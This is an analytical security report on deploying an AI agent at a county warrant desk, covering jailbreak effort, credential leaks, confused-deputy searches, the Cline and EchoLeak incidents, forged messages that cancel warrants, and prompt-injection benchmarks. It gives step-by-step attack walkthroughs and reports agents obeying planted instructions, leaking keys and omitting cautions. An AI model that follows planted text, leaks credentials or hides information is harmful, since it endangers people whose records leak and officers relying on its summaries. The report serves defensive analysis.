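This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and it doesn't reproduce the operators' messages, so outsiders cannot judge how hard Claude was to mislead. Still, the company had little reason to exaggerate how easily a false story worked. The case shows that operators can get a well-trained commercial model to take a long series of harmful actions by lying about their purpose and splitting the task into parts.

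The same methods could also work on an agent at a warrant desk, but Anthropic's way of catching the group might not work there. The group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and at its peak the operation made several requests a second. A clerk who wants one address may need to ask only a few questions, which would not stand out among the day's other queries.

The attackers also had to check Claude's output, because it sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work. A jailbroken county agent could likewise return the wrong address, which might send someone dangerous to a stranger's home.

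### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The best public measurements of jailbreaking come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers systems released up to October 2025. AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of forbidden requests, for every system it tested.

The effort needed to jailbreak a system varied widely. In one comparison, the testers tried to get help with biological misuse from two systems released six months apart. The earlier one took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new method. So developers can make jailbreaking much harder when they invest in it.

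They have invested most in preventing biological misuse, but AISI found other subjects much easier to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. AISI suggests that a subject may be easier to defend when it has few legitimate uses. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to build a biological weapon. Police look up addresses every day, so misuse of those lookups may be harder to prevent.

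A more capable model is not necessarily safer. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance in a public attack competition and found almost no relationship, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). A police agency therefore cannot assume that a vendor's move to a newer model will prevent jailbreaks. Some vendors may also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perhaps to keep data on the department's premises. These are harder to protect because someone who controls the computer, unlike a clerk who can only type into a chat window, can remove the model's refusals or switch off the monitoring around it.

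AISI did not test police agents, and its times cannot be used directly to estimate a clerk's chances. Its testers are experts, so a novice would probably need longer to invent a method, although she could copy a published one. Her goal is also easier, because she needs one answer rather than a method that works for many requests. Getting an address would probably take closer to the 10-minute end of the range than the seven-hour end, and it may take no special effort if she gives a plausible false purpose.

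The times are also about a year old, and attackers and defenders have both kept working since. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the expert labour recorded in its earlier figures.

### Could the employee run the search anyway?

A jailbreak would have given many of the officers in the cases above nothing new, since they already had access and used it. Similarly, if the agent queried every database under a clerk's own identity, a jailbreak would mostly save a dishonest clerk time, because she could log in and run the same searches by hand.

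But the county agent uses a service account, which may open files that the clerk's own login cannot. Recent cases from Georgia show that people without access look for someone who has it. A Hall County deputy resigned after running 10 unauthorised plate searches for a co-worker who could not use the system, according to the Institute for Justice. In Savannah, an immigration agent ran 983 searches with the login of his wife, a police officer, although her department did not share its plate data with his agency. He said he had searched only for the agency's targets. According to IBTimes UK's *ICE Agent Ran 983 Secret License Plate Searches on Mostly Hispanic Drivers*, the department replied that an investigative purpose alone did not give an outsider permission, and it fired his wife.

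Both of them needed a colleague or spouse to cooperate, and the people who helped them lost their jobs. With the county agent, the clerk needs no accomplice and only has to get past the agent's trained refusal.

The agent can also join records that the clerk would struggle to connect herself. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *All Charges Held for Court Against Former Schuylkill County Police Officer* (2026) alleges that a dismissed officer, whose database access still worked, ran 21 searches on his ex-wife, her boyfriend and the contractor who was building her new home. Someone who wants a person's address can often find it by searching for people connected to them. Given one question, an agent could make the same connections across dispatch notes, incident reports and jail bookings, even if the clerk is allowed to open only one of those systems. If she is allowed to open all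 of them, the agent still does in a few minutes what would take her an evening.

An agent could make this misuse easier or harder to detect. Savannah's investigation began when an audit flagged an unusual number of searches from the wife's account. If the county agent runs searches through its own service account, a clerk's 30 queries about one man will be hard to spot among thousands of others. But if the county keeps the conversations, it will have the clerk's requests in her own words, which could be far better evidence than "LMAO" in a search form. Someone would still have to read them, and a false purpose would get past an auditor, as it got past the agent, unless the auditor compared it with the case file.

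## Credential exposure: how an agent leaks or misuses its access

The county agent's service account can open files that a clerk's own login cannot, so an attacker who can use it has more access than many people at the warrant desk. The attacker can steal the credential and log in directly, or get the agent to use it on their behalf. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of systems built from several agents, lists these as separate threats, and a defence against one may not stop the other.

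### Where the credentials sit

The county agent needs a credential for each system behind its tools, including the local records system, the state switch and the mail server. The software around the model attaches these credentials to its requests, so the model doesn't need to see them. In practice, copies end up in places the model can read.

| Where a credential sits | Why it is there | How the model could read or repeat it |
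|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | The agent's software loads its passwords from a file when it starts | A tool that opens files can open this one, and the contents come back as a tool result |
| Environment variable | Developers often pass keys to a program as named values held by the operating system | A tool that runs commands can print the values |
| Context | A developer wrote a key into the operator's rules, or a clerk pasted a password into the chat | The model already has the key and can repeat it in any later output |
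| Tool result | A failed query returned an error message with the login details in it | The software adds the error message to the context |
| Memory | The agent saved notes from an earlier conversation | The software retrieves the notes later, perhaps for a different user |
| Log | The software stores whole requests so that developers can trace faults | An agent that helps to diagnose a fault reads the log |
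| Connector to another service | The connector stores the login for that service | The model normally sees only the connector's name, but badly written connector code may print the key |

One careless act can fall under several rows of this table. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe what happens when a user pastes a key into a chat. The software copies it into the conversation history, the logs and the agent's memory, and the model may write it into code. Deleting the original message leaves the other copies in place.

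The best evidence on how often this happens comes from agent skills, add-on packages of instructions and code that let an agent use an outside service. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. Automated filters picked out 3,156 suspicious ones, which the researchers ran in a sealed environment with fake credentials. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Careless developers caused 437 of these leaks, and the other 83 skills were malicious.

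Printed output and similar exposures made up 1,007 of the 1,371 weaknesses that Chen and colleagues attributed to carelessness. Programmers often make a program print its internal values while they test it, and some forget to remove the print command. On a programmer's own computer, this puts a key on a screen that nobody else sees, but agent software captures whatever a program prints and adds it to the context. One skill for Google's office tools printed its access tokens this way, and a user could retrieve them by asking the agent in plain English.

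These were mostly small projects that anyone could publish, so the 3.1% is weak evidence about a product that a police vendor has tested. But a police product would leak credentials the same way if a contractor left one print command in the code that connects the agent to the records system.

### What the test of agent frameworks found

In *Out on the GenAI Wild West*, the security consultancy ControlPlane describes a test in which agents refused only 41.5% of attacks. It says the root cause was often insecure implementation, such as shared credentials in .env files, the configuration files where developers commonly keep passwords. It also says that when one agent refused a task, the agent in charge frequently reworded the task until it went through.

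Neither claim appears in the original paper. Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, built a mock university information system with seven agents. They built it in two frameworks (software kits for assembling agents), AutoGen and CrewAI, and ran 13 attacks on each version with each of five models, all since superseded, for a total of 130 runs. The agents refused 52.3% of attacks in AutoGen and 30.8% in CrewAI, or 41.5% overall.

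Nguyen and Husain counted an attack as successful if the agent made partial progress or if another safeguard blocked its attempt, so the remaining 58.5% is not a leak rate. Seven of the 13 attacks asked only about the agents' roles, rules and tools.

Two attacks targeted credentials. One was a request to search files for strings that looked like keys. The other was aimed at the metadata service, an internal address from which a program on a cloud server can obtain a temporary key. The results table marks each as successful in five of ten runs, but no real credential leaked. In one run the model Grok 2 invented a "secret" that decoded to "Hello world!". In another it wrote and ran working code to fetch the cloud key, but the request failed because the test system was not on Google's cloud. The results show that older models would often try to obtain credentials when told to, but not how often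 they would have succeeded.

### How a credential gets out

Once a key is in the context, any output that the attacker can see will carry it to him.

The simplest way for an agent to leak a credential is to include it in a reply. A clerk could ask the county agent to repeat an error message that happens to contain the records password. An outsider would need a reply he can read, such as an email from the desk or a public comment. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the security engineer Aonan Guan hijacked three coding agents through text on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults. According to a summary table in VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, two of the agents then posted keys in comments there.

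An agent can also leak a key in the arguments of a tool call. In *Phishing the agent*, the login company Okta told an agent to fill in the inquiry form on a mock business website. The agent put its entire store of passwords and keys into the email address field, though nobody had asked for them. Okta used a small model without the usual safety training, so a commercial model would probably do better. But the software still submitted a password as an email address, which a simple check on the field's format could have stopped.

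Leaks through web addresses are harder to police. An agent that fetches a page sends the full address to the page's server, so whoever runs that server receives any key in the address. Operators therefore limit agents to trusted sites, as Salesforce did after the attack on its enquiry form. A flaw in Claude Code shows how this restriction can fail. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that versions before 2.1.163 could fetch any page on huggingface.co without asking the user. Anyone can publish files on that site, and it counts downloads. An attacker could plant text that made the agent request particular files the attacker had published, then read the stolen data from the pattern of download counts. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists files and environment variables among the data at risk.

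The agent may also write the key into a file that other people can read. In Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot agent, the agent put the keys in a commit (a saved change to a project's code), according to VPN Central. Keys also leak this way by accident. GitGuardian, which sells software that scans for exposed keys, found them in 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It cautions against blaming the tool for the gap, since developers decide what to publish. At a warrant desk, an agent might save a case summary containing a password to a folder that the whole office can open.

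### The Cline case

An AI agent put the coding tool Cline's publishing credential at risk, and someone misused it in February 2026. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's own account.

In December 2025 Cline set up an agent to sort the problem reports on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a report's title and get the agent to run their code.

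The agent could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had no publishing credentials. But it shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job, which held the publishing credentials, would later run them. *Clinejection*, by Khan, the researcher who found the flaw, lists three tokens at risk: two for marketplaces that distribute code editor extensions, and one for npm, a registry from which programmers install software.

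Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not address it until he made it public on 9 February. The company then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing the tokens, but someone deleted the wrong npm token. The management page staff checked afterwards did not list the token still in use, so it showed no active tokens.

On 17 February an outsider used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed a harmful program. That version stayed up for about eight hours before Cline published a corrected one and revoked the token. Rizwan documents the weakness and the later misuse but doesn't explain how the outsider obtained the token. The route through the agent is the obvious candidate.

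Cline has not brought the sorting agent back. It stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and it no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens. When staff replace a credential, they must now test that the old one no longer works.

A sheriff's office could easily repeat the underlying mistake. It might carefully restrict the tip-sorting agent but run it on the same server as a program that copies the whole records system each night. Its review would have to cover that server as well as the agent's own permissions.

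### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate access that someone tricks into using it for a person who has none. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example, in which a compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write statistics into a protected directory. A user who lacked that permission asked the compiler to save some output there and gave the name of the billing file. The compiler's own permission allowed it to overwrite the file.

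*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition for agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each made up of someone who asks and something they may access. The agent is a confused deputy when it opens a record for a user although

(user, record) ∉ R and (agent, record) ∈ R.

The clerk who talks the county agent into opening a file that her own login cannot open meets this condition exactly. An outsider can exploit the same mismatch through a tip. Suppose a man wonders whether there is a warrant for his arrest:

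1. He sends a tip about himself. Planted text in it makes a warrant check, with the answer sent to his email address, look like the desk's normal procedure.
2. Overnight, the model produces a call to query the warrant files. The call contains the function's name, his name and his date of birth, but no credential.
3. The software confirms that the agent has this tool and that the date is in the right format. It then attaches the service account's credential.
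4. The state system receives a valid credential from an account that may make inquiries, so it returns the warrant.
5. The model produces a call to email the result. The software attaches the credential for the mail server and sends the message.

The man now knows about the warrant, though he never saw a key. The key was never in the agent's context, so the agent could not have revealed it even by repeating that whole context to him. Hiding the key keeps him from logging in as the agent, but it does not stop the agent from running the search for him. Changing the key wouldn't help either, because the software would attach the new one to the agent's searches.

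A thief who stole the agent's key could run thousands of searches with his own program, without depending on a model to comply, unless another control such as multi-factor authentication or a network restriction stopped him. The county could cancel the key once it discovered the theft. But if an attacker tricks the agent into misusing its own access, making it a "confused deputy", there is no stolen key to cancel, and the county has to restrict or switch off the agent.

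The weak point is step 3, where the software checks only that the tool exists and that the call is well formed. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three widely used kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a call is allowed with the values the model has filled in. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected payments to an attacker's account. The same call failed once Mellafe Zuvic added a check against a list of approved accounts that the model could not alter.

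A county could use such a list for email because it knows which agencies its warrant desk writes to, and the list would have stopped step 5. Searches are harder to restrict because whether a search is proper depends on its purpose. The software would need some evidence of that purpose, such as a case number or a request from an officer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the question at this point is whether the correct person has authorised the specific action, which a valid credential does not establish.

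### A shared account or each officer's own access

The county could replace the service account with delegated access, in which the agent searches under the identity of the officer making the request. When the officer signs in, the login system would issue a token that lets the agent act on the officer's behalf. The choice between a service account and delegated access affects what a thief can access with a stolen credential and what an investigator can find out later.

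| | One shared service account | Access delegated from each officer |
|---|---|---|
| What a stolen credential opens | Everything that any of the agent's tasks requires | What one officer may see |
| How long it works | Often until someone changes it | Until the token expires or someone cancels it |
| Name in the records system's log | The agent's account | The officer, ideally with the agent named beside her |
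| What a clerk gains by misleading the agent | Records that her own login cannot open | No new records, though perhaps a faster search |
| Work at night with nobody signed in | Possible | Needs a separate arrangement |

Delegated access largely removes the confused deputy problem for staff. It protects much less against text planted by an outsider, which would still cause the agent to run searches in the name of whichever user was signed in.

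An investigator would need a record of what the deputy typed, what else was in the context and which calls followed to find out who chose such a search. Without that record, the log could implicate an innocent person, which a shared account would not do because it doesn't identify an individual user.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented systems reliably let an organisation trace each consequential action to a person, keep the action within what that person delegated, and let people contest it afterwards. *Delegation Without Trust* calls for cryptographic proof that the authority for each step traces back to a person who granted it. That would be useful where one agent passes work to another, since a log might otherwise name only the last agent in the chain.

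The county agent should probably use a mixture of these arrangements. Daytime questions would run with the access of the person asking. The overnight job would keep a service account that can read tips and write a list of suggested searches for the morning, but has no connection to the warrant files. A deputy would then have to approve the search requested by the man in the example, and she might wonder why a tipster wanted an answer by email. She might also approve the whole list without reading it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that an attacker can create conditions in which a person approves whatever the agent presents as urgent.

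### What the remedies leave open

Short-lived tokens limit the damage a stolen token can do. If a token expires after ten minutes, a copy in last month's log is useless. But the agent keeps obtaining new tokens, so anyone who controls the agent has a working one for as long as they control it. Cline's change to its npm publishing has the same limit. An attacker can no longer publish with an old stolen token, but one whose code ran inside the publishing job presumably still could.

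Narrow scopes limit what a token can do, which helps against both theft and misuse. The county has already limited its agent to inquiries, so neither a thief nor an attacker who plants a tip can use its credential to cancel a warrant. But a warrant desk has to search for people, which is what most attackers want to do. Some services also don't offer narrow enough scopes. Khan found that Cline's tokens for nightly releases could publish real ones, because the marketplaces and npm did not separate the two. And a scope normally applies to one call at a time, so under most scopes an agent that may look up one address may look up five hundred. Surapani and colleagues name limits on what an agent can accumulate over many permitted calls as one of the main unsolved problems.

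A broker keeps the key away from the model. The agent names the service it needs, and a separate program adds the credential to the outgoing request, but only if the request is going to that service's own address. Kenney and colleagues tested a broker sold by Corvic AI, where they work. Code in the agent's workspace made a successful authenticated request to GitHub without holding a key. Replies from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive contained no key. All 16 security checks passed, although one connector could not log in because its configuration put the key in the wrong part of the request.

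That is a small test of a company's own product, but the paper openly describes what a broker can't do. It gives each threat a subjective score from 1 to 25, before and after adding the broker. The score for a key pasted into a chat fell from 25 to 4, but planted instructions fell only from 25 to 12, and a connector with too much access from 20 to 15. In the example of the man and the warrant, the broker would only have taken over step 3 and attached the credential to his search. A broker also keeps every key in one place, so a break-in there would be far more serious than a leak from one conversation.

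Rapid revocation limits the damage from a leak only if someone notices the leak and cancels the right key. Cline's staff acted within the hour but failed to cancel the right key. In the study by Chen and colleagues, developers removed exposed keys from 107 projects, but the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of those projects. Deleting a key from a file therefore achieves little unless the service that issued it also stops accepting it.

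If a warrant desk's agent connects to the state switch with the same credential as the dispatchers' terminals, revoking that credential could cut officers off from warrant checks mid-shift, and a supervisor might hesitate to do it. A separate credential for the agent lets her revoke its access within minutes while the dispatchers keep working.

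## What a manipulated agent can disclose, change or conceal

A manipulated county AI agent can send records to people who should not have them and, if it has write access, change them. It can also leave information out of an answer. A supervisor will cut off the agent's access only once she knows something is wrong, and she may never find out about an omission.

### Three conditions for a leak

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that an outsider can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out.

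The county agent meets all three conditions because it searches case files and warrants, reads anonymous tips and sends email. In theory, the county could prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of them, but the warrant desk would lose something different in each case.

If the county removed the agent's access to local records and warrant files, the agent could still sort tips by urgency, and an attacker who planted text in a tip could not use the agent to look up a victim's address. But deputies would have to run every search by hand, and the county bought the agent to do those searches. Tips are also private, since one may accuse a neighbour and make it obvious who reported him. The county would therefore have to clear the agent's context between tips so that an attacker could not use one tip to extract the text of another.

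The county could instead disconnect the tip form and the public mailbox and keep the agent only for questions from deputies and clerks, which would end the overnight work. Strangers could no longer write to the agent directly, but local records would still contain what suspects and witnesses told deputies. Meta's design guideline *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests filtering such an agent's sources by author. That would work poorly here, because the records system lists a deputy as the author of a suspect's words. To keep untrusted content out completely, the county would have to limit the agent to fixed fields, such as dates of birth and warrant numbers, and withhold the narrative of every report.

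Removing the email tool would probably be the least disruptive choice. The agent would leave its summaries in a folder for a clerk to read and send, and other agencies would wait longer for answers at night. A fixed list of approved recipients, as in the previous section, would shorten that wait. Willison lists 14 earlier cases of the problem, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all such flaws, usually with a similar remedy of blocking the route by which data could leave.

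Email is rarely the only way to get data out of an agent. Data can also leave through any tool that makes web requests, an image that a chat window loads, or a link that a user clicks. Blocking all of these routes would not stop a dishonest clerk who jailbreaks the agent, because the answer appears on her own screen.

### EchoLeak: a leak without a click

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats to answer her questions. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that it could not send email on its own. Researchers at the company Aim Security nevertheless found a way to get data out of it in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the team's own account of the attack:

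1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch planted instructions. This email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. The email waits in the mailbox. It repeats its instructions under headings on common office subjects, such as leave of absence, so that Copilot's search will find it for many different questions.
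3. The employee asks Copilot about one of these subjects. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and all of it enters the context.
4. Copilot follows the planted instructions and writes the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. Microsoft had restricted it to approved addresses, but one of these, which belonged to the company's Teams chat service, would fetch content from any other address on request. The data reached the attacker's server through it.

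This is a "zero-click" attack because the employee does not have to click on anything, although she does have to ask Copilot a question. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that worked only if the victim clicked a link in the answer.

Aim Security sold protection against such attacks, but Microsoft accepted its finding and rated the severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025 and reported no known attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of an attacker "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a finished product. This is a slight overstatement, since the only known use was Aim's own test.

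If the county removed its agent's email tool but let the chat window load images from the web, instructions hidden in a tip could still cause the agent to leak a victim's address through an image request. A list of approved sites would help only if none of those sites passed requests on to others.

The county might not detect such a leak on its own network either. To exploit a related flaw called ShadowLeak, reported in June 2025 and since fixed, researchers hid instructions in an email to a user who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT's research agent. The agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and her employer's monitoring could both fail to detect the transfer. A sheriff whose vendor hosts the agent would depend on the vendor's logs.

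### Too much information in a permitted message

An agent can also leak a record while using a permitted tool for a legitimate task and writing to an approved recipient. Suppose a neighbouring county is holding a man and asks the warrant desk whether its warrant is for him. The reply needs to include his date of birth and perhaps a description of his tattoo. But the agent has read the burglary report behind the warrant, and a document attached to the request contains a false instruction that every reply must include the complainant's address. If the agent complies, a list of approved recipients will not stop the email, because the county is on the list.

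Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested whether models put forbidden information into tool calls under this kind of pressure. They count a violation when

present(d, context) ∧ generated(d, f) ∧ ¬allow(s, d, p, r, f).

Here d is a piece of information, s its source, p the purpose of the call, r the recipient, and f the field of the call that contains d. In words, the agent has the information and puts it in the call, although the rules do not allow it there for that purpose and recipient. The confused deputy test in the previous section checks whether the user may open a record. This test applies when the agent may read the record, and checks where the information may go next.

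In each session, the researchers gave a model the age, gender, income bracket and occupation of an invented person and asked it to draft material for a product offer. In most sessions, an untrusted memo claimed that the call had to include these details. The researchers combined six levels of pressure with four versions of the privacy rule. They ran each combination once on each of five models, two from DeepSeek and three from Anthropic, for a total of 120 sessions.

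The model copied at least one forbidden detail into the call in 60 of them, and those calls contained 3.25 of the four details on average. A stricter rule reduced the leaks without ending them:

| Privacy rule shown to the model | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details without authorisation | 14 of 30 |
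| Do not send them for this purpose or to this recipient, whatever a memo claims | 8 of 30 |

Models that had seen a rule broke it in 40 of 90 sessions. Under the strictest rule, neither DeepSeek model leaked anything, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions.

These rates come from one artificial task whose required format had a slot for each forbidden detail, which probably encouraged the models to include those details. One session in six contained no memo, but the published results don't separate those sessions from the rest, so it is unclear how much the memo contributed. The lowest rate, 5 of 24 for Claude Haiku 4.5, is also doubtful, because the researchers' software could extract a call from only 14 of that model's responses. Among those 14, the rate was about 36%. The researchers captured every call on their own system and sent nothing to an outside recipient.

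A supervisor who read only the agent's written answers would have missed many of these leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and the researchers searched their responses for wording about an exception to the rule but found none. In a small replay, a program that compared the calls themselves with the protected details blocked all 21 forbidden calls and allowed the three permitted ones, though it would not recognise a paraphrase of those details.

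An agent can disclose a fact without stating it. If the desk's agent tells most callers that they have no warrant but asks a wanted man to visit the office, he can infer that he has one. Dong and colleagues tested a version of this by checking whether a person's forbidden income changed the type of offer that the DeepSeek models chose. It did not in any of 60 calls, but that is reassuring only for that narrow task.

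### Changing a record

An agent that can write to records can do harm without sending data to anyone. Meta's guideline therefore widens the condition about sending data out to cover any agent that can "change state or communicate externally". Meta advises against combining more than two of the three properties in one session unless a person supervises the agent.

The county agent can only make inquiries. Suppose the county also lets it cancel entries, perhaps because staff are slow to remove recalled warrants. A wanted man could then try this:

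1. He emails the desk. Part of his email imitates a separate message from the court clerk, which gives his case number and reports that a judge has recalled the warrant.
2. The model treats the forged message as genuine, as several models did with forged senders in the tests by Choi and colleagues.
3. It produces a call to cancel the warrant. The software attaches the service account's credential, and the state system accepts the call, because this desk is responsible for the entry.
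4. A week later, an officer stops the man and gets no hit.

The court would still have the warrant, and a clerk who compared the court's list with the state's would see that it was missing from the state's. The FBI's routine checks probably would not catch this, because they concern records that are on file and this one is gone. According to the manual on UCJIS, NCIC rejects records with certain common errors, FBI staff check the quality of records, and the FBI sends agencies records to validate.

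An attacker could also use write access to add a false warrant, which might get an enemy detained, although the officer is supposed to confirm a warrant before arresting anyone. A false entry in NCIC's file of violent people might be more dangerous, because officers act on those warnings without confirmation and would approach an ordinary driver expecting violence.

### What one wrong warrant record did

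In Alabama in 2004, one outdated record led to an arrest within minutes, with no AI involved. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Herring v. United States* (2009) describes the sequence in detail.

Bennie Dean Herring drove to the Coffee County sheriff's department to collect something from his impounded truck. An investigator asked the county's warrant clerk whether Herring was wanted. She found no warrant in her own county, so she asked the clerk in neighbouring Dale County, who found an active one in the sheriff's database there. The Coffee County clerk told the investigator and asked the Dale County clerk to fax a copy of the warrant to confirm it.

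The Dale County clerk could not find the paper warrant. She called a court clerk and learned that the court had recalled the warrant five months earlier, but the recall had never reached the sheriff's database. She immediately warned Coffee County. This took 10 to 15 minutes, and by then officers had pulled Herring over, arrested him, and found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in his truck.

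The mistake was discovered because someone looked for the original warrant. A second search of the database would have returned the same wrong result. If Dale County had used an AI agent to answer confirmation requests by searching that database, the agent would presumably have confirmed the warrant. The officers acted before the fax arrived, so even a careful check came too late for Herring.

The Court voted five to four to allow prosecutors to use the evidence, because the error was isolated negligence. It added that courts should exclude evidence if police had been reckless in maintaining a warrant system or had knowingly made false entries to justify arrests. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, wrote that the ruling would most seriously affect innocent people arrested because of careless recordkeeping.

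It isn't obvious how the ruling would apply if an outsider changed a warrant record through an AI agent. The sheriff's staff would not have knowingly entered anything false, but a defendant could argue that it was reckless to let an agent that reads anonymous email enter or cancel warrants.

### An accurate record and a misleading summary

An agent that can only read records leaves the warrant file intact, but its summary can mislead an officer just as badly.

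A reply from NCIC may contain several records. According to NCIC's *TOU 21-3* (2021), a technical update for agencies that use the system, a positive response lists wanted people and foreign fugitives first, then records from other files, including those on missing people and gangs. Even without an attack, an agent that shortens a long reply could keep the warrant at the top and drop a warning further down.

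An attacker can also try to make the agent omit a caution from its summary. Suppose a man's local file contains a caution that he has threatened deputies. At his next arrest, he tells a deputy that the caution was really about his brother, and the deputy types this into the report. A colleague reading the report would see that the claim came from the suspect, but the agent might treat it as a correction and leave the caution out of its summary. The caution remains unchanged in the file, but an officer at a traffic stop may read only the summary.

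EchoLeak is the closest demonstration. Ravia reports that one more instruction in the planted email, presented as a compliance requirement, could also get Copilot to leave that email out of its references, so the employee would not see where the instructions had come from. A model might be more careful with a safety warning than with a source, but the result still makes it hard to assume that a summary mentions everything relevant that the agent has read.

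Meta's guideline does not cover a manipulated agent that leaves a warning out of its response. It puts misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection. That is a poor fit for a traffic stop, though it may be fair for a travel assistant, one of Meta's examples. Police Chief Magazine's *Inside the FBI/CJIS* recounts how a man shot and killed an officer during a traffic encounter in 2022. The man had a record of violence and had threatened to shoot police, but NCIC had no record of him available at the time. In that case the warning was missing from the database, and having it might not have saved the officer. But an officer whose agent leaves out an existing warning would approach the car knowing just as little.

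### Which of these harms hit confirmation would catch

Hit confirmation checks a match only after someone has reported it. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *24x7 Hit Confirmation Requirements* (2020), the agency that entered the warrant checks the person's identity as well as the warrant. The procedure therefore works much better against false matches than against concealed ones.

| What the agent did | Would hit confirmation catch it? |
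|---|---|
| Sent a record to an outsider | No. Confirmation comes before an arrest or seizure, not before an email |
| Reported a warrant that does not exist | Yes. The agency that supposedly entered it has no such record |
| Matched a real warrant to the wrong person | Usually, if the officer supplies enough identifying details |
| Entered a false warrant | Yes, if someone looks for the original. Probably not, if they look only at the database |
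| Entered a false warning about violence | No. Officers do not have to confirm these warnings |
| Cancelled a valid warrant | No. There is no hit to confirm |
| Left a match out of its answer | No. The officer does not know whom to ask |

Whether confirmation catches a false warrant depends partly on who does it. The Department of Justice lets an agency arrange for another agency, such as a local dispatch centre, to answer the confirmation requests it receives. A dispatcher who can see the database but not the court's papers would repeat the error. The officer may also have to wait, because the entering agency can meet Nlets's ten-minute deadline for urgent requests by giving a later time for confirming the record.

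Confirmation could reveal an omitted match only by accident. Suppose a driver has warrants for unpaid fines in one county and armed robbery in another, and the agent reports only the first. The officer contacts the first county, which has to confirm only its own record. A clerk there might run the driver's name through NCIC and notice the robbery warrant, but the request doesn't require her to.

Logs could help an investigator later, depending on how the omission happened. If the agent skipped the search because planted text said it had already been done, NCIC would have no record of an inquiry, and an auditor could notice that the traffic stop lacked one. But if the agent ran the search and then left out the match, the log would show a normal inquiry, and the auditor would have to compare the database's reply with the agent's summary to find the omission. The officer could have made the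 same comparison during the stop if her screen had shown both.

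## How often the attacks succeed in tests

Researchers test for prompt injection by giving an agent an ordinary task and planting hostile text in something it has to read. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In tests published in 2026, this rate ranged from zero to over 90%, depending on the model, the safeguards, the number of attempts and how hard the attackers tried.

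### How a test is built

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built the test that many researchers still use as their model. A version for the county agent would have four parts:

1. The legitimate task, such as summarising the night's tips for the morning sergeant.
2. The planted text, in a place that an outsider could really reach, such as the second half of a tip.
3. The attacker's goal, such as an email to an outside address with a victim's new address in it.
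4. Two checks. One inspects the simulated mail server to see whether that email went out. The other determines whether the sergeant got a correct summary.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote both checks as ordinary code. A language model used as the judge might have to read the planted text and could be misled by it.

AgentDojo simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs every legitimate task with every attacker goal in the same setting, so the office's 40 tasks and 6 goals make 240 cases, and the four settings make 629 in total. Each agent gets three scores: how many tasks it completes when nobody attacks, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

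The attack score is misleading without the other two. An agent that refused every request would never carry out an attack, but it would be useless at a warrant desk. A weak model can also look safe because it fails at the task the attacker sets, which may be why the more capable models of 2024 were easier to attack.

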